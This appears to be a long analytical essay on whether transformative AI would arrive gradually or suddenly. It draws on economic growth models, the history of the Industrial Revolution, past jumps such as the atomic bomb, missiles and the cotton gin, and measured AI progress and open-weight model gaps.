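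Surveys also show that AI has spread faster than its benefits. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing companies, the share is above 60%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37% of the companies it surveyed said AI had affected their operating profit, no more than in its previous survey.

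The adoption figures for AI and electric motors aren't directly comparable, because one counts users and the other measures share of power. A quarter of businesses were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power after 17 years. But a company may count as an AI user even if it only uses a chatbot to draft a few letters. If electricity use had been counted the same way, a factory with one electric motor and fifty steam-driven machines would have been included.

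### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A new model may be much more capable than the last, but people still have to build reliable products with it, learn to use them, and change their organisations and laws. Narayanan and Kapoor think these later steps limit how fast AI changes the economy, and they cite David's history of factory electrification as an example.

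They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools for a long time before relying on them.

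The main reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, help redesign procedures and train staff. It also reaches new users over the internet, so no one has to install a machine in each workplace. Carollo and colleagues see signs that AI is already speeding up research and development, including AI research, which could bring the related inventions sooner.

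How much this would help depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a company needs ten years to reorganise around AI. Six of those years go on planning, writing software and training, and the other four on waiting for regulators and for old equipment to wear out. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the waiting unchanged, the total is:

*6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years*

Adoption takes less than half as long, but further progress in AI planning could never bring it below four years. A software company might hardly have to wait, while a hospital or power company might have to wait a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about hospitals even if AI transforms software companies within a few years.

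The 2026 surveys are inconclusive. The share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat, which fits slow adoption, but most companies had not yet tried using AI on a large scale to reorganise themselves. A better test would be whether companies that start later take less time to benefit than those that started in 2023.

New companies may also matter more than changes at old ones. The industries that built new factories were the first to give each machine its own motor, and a company founded around AI would likewise have no old organisation to rebuild. It could take customers from slower rivals, so AI could spread through an industry faster than the existing companies change. In fields such as medicine, though, the new company would still have to satisfy the same regulators and win patients' trust.

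## Was the Industrial Revolution a sudden break in economic growth?

The Industrial Revolution permanently raised Britain's growth rate, but British data show no sudden jump. English productivity had been rising slowly for more than 150 years before the first mechanised cotton mills, and even after 1800 no single year brought as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate. The change looks much more abrupt when viewed over ten thousand years. Researchers disagree about whether it continued a long, smooth acceleration or marked a switch to a new kind of economy. Transformative AI is usually defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, so this disagreement affects how sudden people should expect an AI transition to be.

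### From "take-off" to slow growth

Economic historians once thought that Britain's economy took off within a generation. In 1960 Walt Rostow dated the take-off to 1783–1802. Estimates published by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole in 1962 also showed growth in income per person speeding up sharply around 1800.

In the 1980s Nick Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth estimates downwards, and Crafts's rates for income per person were only about a third of Deane and Cole's. Much of the difference came from the weight given to cotton and other fast-growing industries. If one industry makes up 10% of an economy and grows by 6% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%, the whole economy grows by about 1%. A historian who mistakenly gives that industry a 25% share will calculate 1.9%.

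Slower growth after 1760 also implies that Britain was already richer in 1760 than people had thought, so more of its growth must have come earlier. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed incomes back to 1270 and found slow growth over the whole period. The strongest spells before 1700 were around the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century.

Income per person can rise without any progress in technology, because a plague leaves more land for each survivor. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, therefore estimated productivity from wages and population. In its simplest form, their equation is:

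*ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − α × ln(population)*

Here α measures how much wages fall when more people share the same land. If α is 0.5 and the population doubles, wages should fall by 29%. If they fall by only 15%, productivity must have risen by about 20%. England had almost the same population and wages in 1630 as in 1300, which suggests productivity hardly rose in between. After that, wages were higher than the old relationship between population and wages implied.

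| Researchers | Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane and Cole | British income per person | 1760–1800 | 0.5% |
| Deane and Cole | British income per person | 1800–1830 | 1.6% |
| Crafts | British income per person | 1760–1800 | 0.2% |
| Crafts | British income per person | 1800–1830 | 0.5% |
| Broadberry and colleagues | English income per person | 1270–1700 | 0.2% |
| Broadberry and colleagues | British income per person | 1700–1870 | 0.5% |
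| Bouscasse and colleagues | English productivity | 1250–1600 | 0% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | English productivity | 1600–1800 | 0.2% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | English productivity | 1810–1860 | 0.5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the date of the first speed-up in the productivity series from the data, allowing dates from 1550 to 1800, and found strong support for 1600. They fixed the second at 1810 and assumed one average growth rate on each side of it, so their result can't show whether growth rose within a few years around 1810 or gradually over half a century.

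The size of the second speed-up depends on how Bouscasse and colleagues treat land. In 1560, people, draught animals and firewood supplied nearly nine-tenths of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed land for food, fodder or trees. By 1850, coal supplied 92%. Bouscasse and colleagues count the shrinking importance of land as a change in the structure of the economy, separate from productivity, and find that productivity grew 5% a decade after 1800. Holding land's importance fixed raises that figure to 16%. The higher figure may be the better measure of how quickly people's ability to produce things changed, because learning to replace land with coal was surely technical progress.

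But the switch to coal was gradual too. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700. Total energy use grew by about 0.6% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 1.6% in the second half, and 2.6% from 1800 to 1850.

Neither productivity estimate implies a jump of ten years or more. In the first, growth rose from 2% to 5% a decade, so each year brought roughly two and a half years of progress at the earlier rate. With land's importance held fixed, the earlier rate was 3% a decade, and each year of faster growth brought roughly five years of progress at that rate. A historian with only one figure per decade could still mistake this steady growth for a jump of 15 years in the first case or 40 in the second.

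Many workers would hardly have noticed the speed-up at first, because rapid population growth held wages down through the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

### Mokyr's large and small inventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr drew a distinction in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that may help explain why growth stayed so slow in the age of the steam engine and the spinning mule. He separated "macroinventions", which are radically new ideas without a clear precedent, from "microinventions", which are small improvements that make existing technology cheaper, more reliable or less wasteful. Mokyr argued that most gains in productivity come from microinventions, but that these eventually run out unless a macroinvention gives people something new to improve.

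Newcomen's steam engine was a new way to turn heat into motion, but it burned so much coal that its main use was pumping water out of mines. Steam didn't add much to British growth until after more than a century of smaller improvements.

A macroinvention does not have to cause a jump, because the term describes how new an idea is, not how well the first machine works. The *Great Eastern* was closer to the opposite case, a huge jump in size that relied mostly on techniques shipbuilders already had.

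Mokyr still considered the Industrial Revolution a fundamental break, calling it "a phase transition in economic history" (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone). It was unusual because growth continued, whereas earlier long periods of prosperity in Song China and the Dutch Republic faded. Someone living in Britain in 1820 could have seen that the economy was growing but could not have told whether the growth would last.

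### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so the output estimates mainly follow population. Hanson's preferred model has three stages, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
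|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Total growth can speed up without any sector changing pace if a fast-growing sector starts out tiny inside a slow-growing economy. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while the rest hardly grows. The new sector is still only about 3% of the economy after 75 years, but it is half after 150 years.

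To allow for sharper or smoother transitions, Hanson combined the old and new modes with this formula:

*total output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)*

When *a* is 1, the total is the sum of the two outputs. When *a* is very large, the total equals the larger one, so growth switches abruptly from one rate to the other. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Farming competed with hunting for the same land and labour, so it replaced hunting fairly sharply. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

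So even in a model built from separate growth modes, the Industrial Revolution was a slow transition, with industry becoming the larger part only around 2020. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, rather than every six, because by this account the economy was still partway through the change.

Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best single curve of the accelerating kind described below. But the modes model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. A version with four modes, simply added together, fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%, so the data can't settle how many modes there were. That version splits the industrial era into a mode that doubled every 58 years and took over in 1730, and another that doubled every 15 years and took over in 1903.

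### How growth can reach infinity by a fixed date

The rival explanation does not require separate growth modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed that more people have more ideas, which allow the world to feed more people.

The model has two parts. First, land is fixed, so extra people lower everyone's income until the population stops growing. Better technology raises the number of people the land can support, and the population grows to match. Second, each person has the same chance of inventing something. Everyone can use a new idea at once, unlike a field or a plough, so a world with twice as many people improves its technology twice as fast. Together these give:

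*yearly growth rate of population = k × population*

In exponential growth the rate on the left would be constant. Here it rises as the population does. Writing *p* for population and *t* for time, the equation becomes *dp/dt = k × p²*. Dividing both sides by *p*² shows what happens to 1/*p*:

*d(1/p)/dt = −k*

So 1/*p* falls by the same amount every year and eventually reaches zero, at which point *p* is infinite. If the population starts at *p*₀, this happens after 1 ÷ (*k* × *p*₀) years, which is one divided by the starting growth rate.

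For example, suppose a population of 100 million grows at 0.1% a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes 500 years, the next 250, the one after that 125, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,000 years, so the population would become infinite by then.

This pattern fits some of the record well. In Kremer's figures, world population rose about sevenfold between 1500 and 1960, from 425 million to 3 billion, and its growth rate rose about eightfold, from 0.25% to 2% a year. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger starting populations had faster technological change and population growth.

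In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended such a curve forward and predicted an infinite population in November 2026. But world population was a little over eight billion in 2023. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as families have grown richer and had fewer children. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown.

The economist David Roodman used total world output instead, since rich societies can spend more on research even when their populations stop growing. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used a more general equation, which also included random shocks. Without the shocks, it is:

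*yearly growth rate of output = s × output^B*

Kremer's simple model has a *B* of 1, and exponential growth has a *B* of 0. In a reply to a critic, Roodman estimated a *B* of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. If *B* is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (*B* × starting growth rate) years. The table shows an economy that starts at 100 and initially grows by 2% a year. The first row shows linear growth, in which the economy adds the same amount each year.

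| *B* | After 25 years | After 40 years | After 75 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (linear) | 150 | 180 | 250 | never |
| 0 (exponential) | 165 | 223 | 448 | never |
| 0.55 (Roodman) | 179 | 287 | about 2,400 | after 91 years |
| 1 (Kremer) | 200 | 500 | – | after 50 years |

With random shocks included, the date at which output becomes infinite varies widely. Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BC, and the median date was 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that the equation must fail at some point.

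Roodman also used the model to test whether the Industrial Revolution was just part of a smooth acceleration. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, using the data before each date, output was again above the 90th percentile. The three results suggest that nineteenth-century growth was unusually fast, even given that growth was already accelerating. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

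### Are the ancient data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence for accelerating growth, thinks the figures before about 1500 are too poor to choose between these models. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

The apparent acceleration in population growth after AD 1 depends on one doubtful number, the world population in that year. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.075% afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 300 million, growth was about 0.04% a year in both periods and the acceleration disappears. Kremer took the low figure from an atlas that defended it partly on the grounds that it fitted a smoothly rising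 curve.

Garfinkel also estimated *B* from the population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is compatible with both steady exponential growth and substantial acceleration. He concluded that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had few educated people and did almost no organised research, so they may have been unable to grow at modern rates.

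The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the ancient data were bad but drew a different conclusion. He argued that throwing them out leaves people with the simpler theory, and that growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, when the records are better. He also argued that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies doesn't explain a sudden change unless the differences all arose together. Garfinkel replied that they roughly did, over a few centuries, and that a single long transition would also look like acceleration while it was happening.

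Some newer work supports a break around 1700. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that population followed one accelerating curve until about 1693 and then a much steeper one, with roughly four times as many people added per year. But the early part of this result depends on similarly weak estimates. Garfinkel's caution seems right for the period before 1500. Roodman, too, accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be over.

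### Philippon's straight lines

The economist Thomas Philippon questions whether productivity grows exponentially even in modern times. His 2022 paper *Additive Growth* found that across countries and periods, total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, its growth rate is 2% at first and 1% once it reaches 200. NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* explains that a falling growth rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean people have become less inventive.

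The finding has held up in further tests on American data. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, started by assuming that linear growth was unlikely, but the evidence still favoured linear growth over exponential growth. Professional economists' forecasts and productivity records from other countries also fitted the linear model better.

Over longer periods, the yearly gain in productivity has changed. A 2023 version of Philippon's paper dates increases in it to around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two are within a few decades of the speed-ups that Bouscasse and colleagues describe. This makes the Industrial Revolution one of several increases, each followed by a long period of steady gains. The pattern is evidence against the yearly gain rising on its own between these increases, but it doesn't directly contradict Kremer or Roodman, because total output also depends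 on the number of people and machines.

### What would be normal next time?

If the next transition resembled the British one, annual productivity growth might rise by a few tenths of a percentage point, or by a little over one point on the higher estimate. Statisticians could need a decade or more to confirm the smaller change. On Philippon's reading, in a normal transition productivity would begin to rise by a larger amount each year, and that amount would stay the same for a century or so. The growth rate would therefore slowly fall after its initial rise.

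Under Garfinkel's account of a one-off transition, another could happen if a new technology removed whatever limits growth today, but the past would give little reason to expect it at any particular time.

If Roodman is right, growth would keep accelerating as the world economy expanded, without a separate transition. With a *B* of 0.55, each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by 46%. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate and ignoring shocks, the next three doublings under Roodman's equation would take about 16, 11 and 7 years. People would see growth rising well before it became extreme.

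Hanson's model allows by far the largest change. If the next growth mode sped up growth as much as earlier ones did, the preferred version implies an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years, depending on which past transition the next one resembles. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the change to take less than five years and to come within about a century. Such a short transition is hard to reconcile with the slow arrival of industry in the same model. The predicted timing is also weak, because by one of Hanson's calculations the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

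Under the model, an early sign of a new growth rate would be a small part of the economy already growing at that rate. Hanson tentatively offers scientific journals as an example from the Industrial Revolution. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took roughly a century to double.

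## Were past jumps foreseen, and who gained from them?

A few people foresaw some of the largest jumps, though usually not their dates. Physicists had been discussing atomic energy for forty years before 1945, and anyone studying rockets in the 1940s could have worked out that a transatlantic missile would be far faster than a plane. Being first seldom gave anyone a long lead. Whitney earned little from the cotton gin because planters copied it, and the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years.

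### Weak first versions and divided experts

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, examined advances such as flight, the telegraph, penicillin and the laser, and found that the first version is usually almost useless. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for example, was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

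Korzekwa's explanation is that the easiest way to reach a milestone is to give up whatever it doesn't require. Designers trying to get a bomber across the ocean could sacrifice its ability to carry weapons for range. Theodore Maiman seems to have won the race to build a laser partly because his competitors were trying more practical designs, which were harder to get right.

People can take a weak first version as a sign that a better one may follow, but they may not have long to prepare. Lasting Atlantic telegraph service began eight years after the first cable, while surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the first laser.

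Korzekwa also found that major advances tended to follow less famous ones. For example, two other processes for fixing nitrogen came shortly before the Haber process, which made cheap fertiliser possible. This pattern may mean little, because most of the cases date from a period when technology in general was speeding up.

Experts often disagreed until somebody succeeded. The team behind the first Atlantic cable argued about how signals travel through a very long wire. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the first bomb to fail completely. Few of the researchers trying to build a laser believed in the design that won. Doubts about penicillin delayed it for about ten years. Korzekwa thinks that in most of these cases the experts at least agreed on what they didn't know.

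So disagreement among experts is a poor reason to assume that an advance is far away. It isn't a sign that one is close either, since Korzekwa studied successes, and experts presumably disagree just as much about ideas that never work.

Most of the cases also began as suggestions for the AI Impacts search for jumps. A reader objected that computers, guns and mobile phones had developed without a sudden jump, and that AI might do the same. Korzekwa agreed and added that there might never be a clear "first version" of transformative AI. But he pointed out that penicillin and the Haber process had not turned out to be jumps either. He gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the study's four patterns was mostly wrong.

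### Forty years of talk about atomic energy

Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the rule about first versions. The Manhattan Project had very little nuclear material and worked quickly and in secret, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. With more time and material, they might first have built a device too large for any plane to carry.

People knew roughly how much energy atoms held long before anyone could release it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces discussion of this energy back to the discovery of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". About a decade later, he estimated that radioactive elements held nearly a million times as much energy as anyone had obtained from the same weight of other matter. By then, H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs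 in a novel.

Soddy's figure implied an enormous jump in explosive power, but it did not show when the jump would come. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called talk of using atomic energy with existing methods and knowledge "moonshine". He had good reason. Researchers at his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit that the experiment used far more energy than it released.

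The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round this, a chain reaction in which each split atom releases particles that split others. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study by Grace, he secretly patented the idea in 1934 and correctly predicted that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But an official could reasonably have ignored the patent in 1934, because Szilard didn't know which element would work and parts of the patent relied on particles that nobody had observed.

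The missing piece came in December 1938, when chemists in Berlin split uranium. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes a letter Szilard wrote as soon as he heard the news, in which he said the discovery might lead to "atomic bombs". Badash and colleagues found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but most nuclear physicists still thought that if anyone built one, it would be the next generation. The first test came six and a half years after the Berlin discovery.

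As the bomb came closer, less of the work was visible to outsiders, and anyone who relied on journals would have had less evidence of a bomb in 1944 than in 1939. Szilard persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results, but this largely stopped working when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie went ahead with a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI credits that paper with prompting several governments to start weapons programmes. Secrecy later returned, and Inference, a science review, notes that the American discoverers of plutonium had to wait until after the war to publish the details.

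Even a warning to the president had little effect. Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt in 1939, and he set up a committee, but their warning doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

### How rocket records pointed to the missile

The intercontinental missile was easier to predict because weaker rockets came first. In AI Impacts' altitude records, the German V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometres in 1942 and 174.6 kilometres in 1944. Those heights also show roughly how far such a rocket could travel. Ignoring air resistance, an object launched straight up rises half as far as the same speed would carry it at the best angle, so:

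*greatest distance = 2 × greatest height*

A rocket that could climb 174.6 kilometres could travel about 350 kilometres across the ground. Its horizontal speed would be roughly 2,500 knots, almost nine times the 288 knots that AI Impacts gives for the fastest transatlantic plane of 1945. Anyone who did this calculation would have known that the first rocket to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a wide margin.

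The date depended on how far rockets could fly. The shortest crossing, about 1,600 miles (2,600 kilometres), was a little over seven times the V-2's range. Soviet rockets could travel about 600 kilometres in 1950 and 1,200 in 1953. If their range had kept doubling every three years, they could have made the crossing in about 1956. The R-7 flew in August 1957. This forecast uses two points picked with hindsight, and the Soviet programme was secret, so few people could have made it at the time.

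A graph of the fastest Atlantic crossings would not have helped forecasters predict the jump in speed from rockets, because rockets could not appear on it until they had enough range to cross the ocean. Forecasters needed to track range, the rockets' main weakness. They had nothing similar to track for nuclear weapons, because there were no small nuclear explosions before the first large one.

### Whitney's patent and the planters who copied it

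Whitney foresaw the value of his gin but couldn't keep much of it. He and his partner, Phineas Miller, wanted planters to bring their cotton to ginning depots across the South rather than buy gins. *Cotton gin and US patent legislation* (Dewey, 2023) puts their charge at roughly two-fifths of the profit on the crop.

That price made copying very attractive. Suppose a planter expected to make $1,000 from a crop, and a local blacksmith could build a copy for $150. Using the depot would cost $400 every year, so the copy would pay for itself in the first season. The machine was simple enough to build from a drawing. Many planters made small changes to the design and then claimed they were not infringing the patent.

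The patent act of 1793 helped people who copied the gin, because it seemed to cover only those who both made and used a copy. Miller and Whitney lost their first trial, in 1797, partly because of that wording, which Congress changed in 1800. Olmsted's memoir, which is sympathetic to Whitney, counts more than sixty lawsuits in Georgia before a court decided one on its merits. A federal court upheld the patent in 1807, when its fourteen-year term was ending.

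Selling the rights to state governments worked better. South Carolina agreed in 1801 to pay $50,000, then suspended payment and sued to recover what it had already paid, but eventually honoured the deal. North Carolina and Tennessee also taxed saws to pay for the patent rights. Legal costs used up much of the money, and Dewey concludes that Whitney made little profit.

A lower charge might have earned the partners more, since fewer planters would have had a reason to copy the gin. But the partners would still have had to enforce their patent in places where most jurors wanted cheap ginning.

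### How much do innovators usually keep?

Whitney's experience seems to have been fairly normal. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* describes research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest has gone to customers through lower prices.

Nordhaus looked for the extra profit that companies make when an innovation cuts their costs by more than they cut their prices. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. If the benefit to society is the same every year and people discount future money at a rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total is:

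*share kept = 7% × r ÷ (r + 20%)*

With a discount rate of 9%, this comes to about 2.2%. Without the decay, the innovator would keep the full 7%.

Nordhaus used the dot-com boom as an example. If productivity growth in "new economy" industries had risen from 5% to 15% a year after 1995, it would have created about $75 billion of extra benefit a year at first. If companies could keep 90% of that benefit, their combined value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000. But 90% is about thirteen times the share that Nordhaus estimated companies keep at first.

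The 2.2% is an average, so some innovators get much more. It also leaves out ordinary returns on investment, and a company can do well on those alone. A large total benefit also doesn't mean that everyone gained. Planters, mill owners and people who bought cotton cloth benefited from the gin, while much of the harm fell on enslaved people.

### Four years of nuclear monopoly

Unlike Whitney, governments can defend a lead with secrecy and force. Even so, what Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the "brief period of US nuclear monopoly" ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

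Physicists in several countries had understood the general idea of an atomic bomb since 1939, and Hiroshima showed that one would work. The hard part was producing the uranium or plutonium, which is why factories and nuclear material made up most of the Manhattan Project's cost. The Soviet Union had to build its own reactors and find enough uranium to fuel them. Spies, most famously the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually credit the spying with saving the Soviets a year or two.

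At first, the United States had few atomic bombs with which to exploit its lead. According to a count that AI Impacts cites, it had built nine by the end of its 1946 tests and exploded five, leaving four.

The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in chemical explosives, but the United States had it for only four years before the Soviet Union built one. The Soviet Union could catch up quickly by using the same new technology instead of improving chemical explosives.

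The Soviet lead in missiles was even shorter. An American Atlas missile flew its full range in November 1958, fifteen months after the Soviet R-7's first success. New Space Economy (2026) reports that the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, used sites too large to hide from spy planes, and was soon replaced by better missiles. The R-7 was much more useful for launching spacecraft.

### The lead of the best AI models

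An AI company can keep a model closed, so that customers use it only through the company's service, or release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long a lead in AI lasts.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed models. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Other estimates from 2026 are longer:

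| Comparison | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka, December | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average from January to May | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 tests, eight of which have private questions. The gap is larger on the private tests, which may mean that developers of open models tune their models more heavily to tests they can see. If so, three months probably underestimates the lead on work that doesn't resemble a public test.

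Customers also compare prices. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the model scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and cost half as much to use. The newsletter Interconnects argues that once open models can do a task, they sharply cut its cost, but that closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks. A company that sells closed models can therefore continue to earn money from a short lead if it keeps renewing that lead.

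### What makes a lead hard to copy

Closed AI companies keep their models and sell access to them, much as Whitney wanted to keep his gins and have planters bring him their cotton. They are better protected than he was, because customers can't see a model's weights, whereas a planter who looked inside a gin could have a copy made. Rivals can still learn from published research, hire away staff, or train their own models on a closed model's answers. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others also know it is worth funding, as with the bomb.

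Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, which protects the leaders in roughly the way that the cost of uranium and plutonium plants protected the United States. But theft would help a rival much more in AI. The Soviet Union still needed plutonium after it had Fuchs's information, while stolen weights are a finished model that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

The thief would still need computers to run it. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Giving away the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which would spread it further than Moonshot could alone.

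These measured leads cover only released models. A company that kept its best model for its own use could be further ahead without outsiders knowing, as the United States was in 1944.

A lead of a few months would also matter more if progress sped up. The four-month gap Epoch AI measured equaled 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If all the companies improved twice as fast and the gap stayed at four months, it would equal 16 points. Unlike Whitney's cotton gin, an AI model can help develop its successor, so the gap could also grow longer if the leader's model did this better than its rivals' models.

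## Has AI progress so far been smooth or sudden?

On the measures researchers usually track, AI has improved quickly but without a ten-year jump. Progress became roughly twice as fast when a new kind of model arrived in 2024, and there are signs that it has sped up again since late 2025, most clearly in OpenAI's pretraining loss. But the jump formula can hardly detect a jump in a field that moves this fast, and several famous mathematical problems were solved very suddenly in autumn 2026.

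### Chess, image recognition and GPT-3

AI Impacts examined two well-known stretches of AI history and found no jump as large as ten years of progress in either. The rating of the best chess program rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress.

The other case was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. The winner's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. Measured against the one earlier change, the jump is:

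*(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years*

A trend based on a single change isn't very reliable. The formula also could not have produced ten years here, because even a program that made no mistakes would have scored only 9.8.

In 2020 people disagreed about GPT-3, an OpenAI language model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The blogger nostalgebraist called OpenAI's paper on the model disappointing and saw little more than a bigger GPT-2. The writer Gwern Branwen saw evidence that size alone was producing new abilities. The paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gave both views some support. It reported that pretraining loss kept falling along roughly the same curve as in smaller models. But a version with 13 billion weights got two-digit addition right about half the time, while the full model, with 175 billion, got it right almost every time.

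### The speed-up of 2024

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Starting in 2024, AI companies used far more reinforcement learning to make "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one.

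Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up at that point. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity, to the early part of the data for each of the four measures, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. For three of the measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

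The three measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on mathematics tests, and the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. All three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

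The one-off gain in 2024 was modest in years. On Anthropic's version of the index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and o1 scored 142.5. The two models came out about six months apart. If the index had been rising by around eight points a year, half its later rate, the jump was:

*12.5 ÷ 8 − 0.5 = about 1 year*

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they used to double every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), but since 2024 they have doubled roughly every three and a half months (about tenfold a year). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated these figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the recalculation. The horizons were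 much less certain, since one plausible kind of error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

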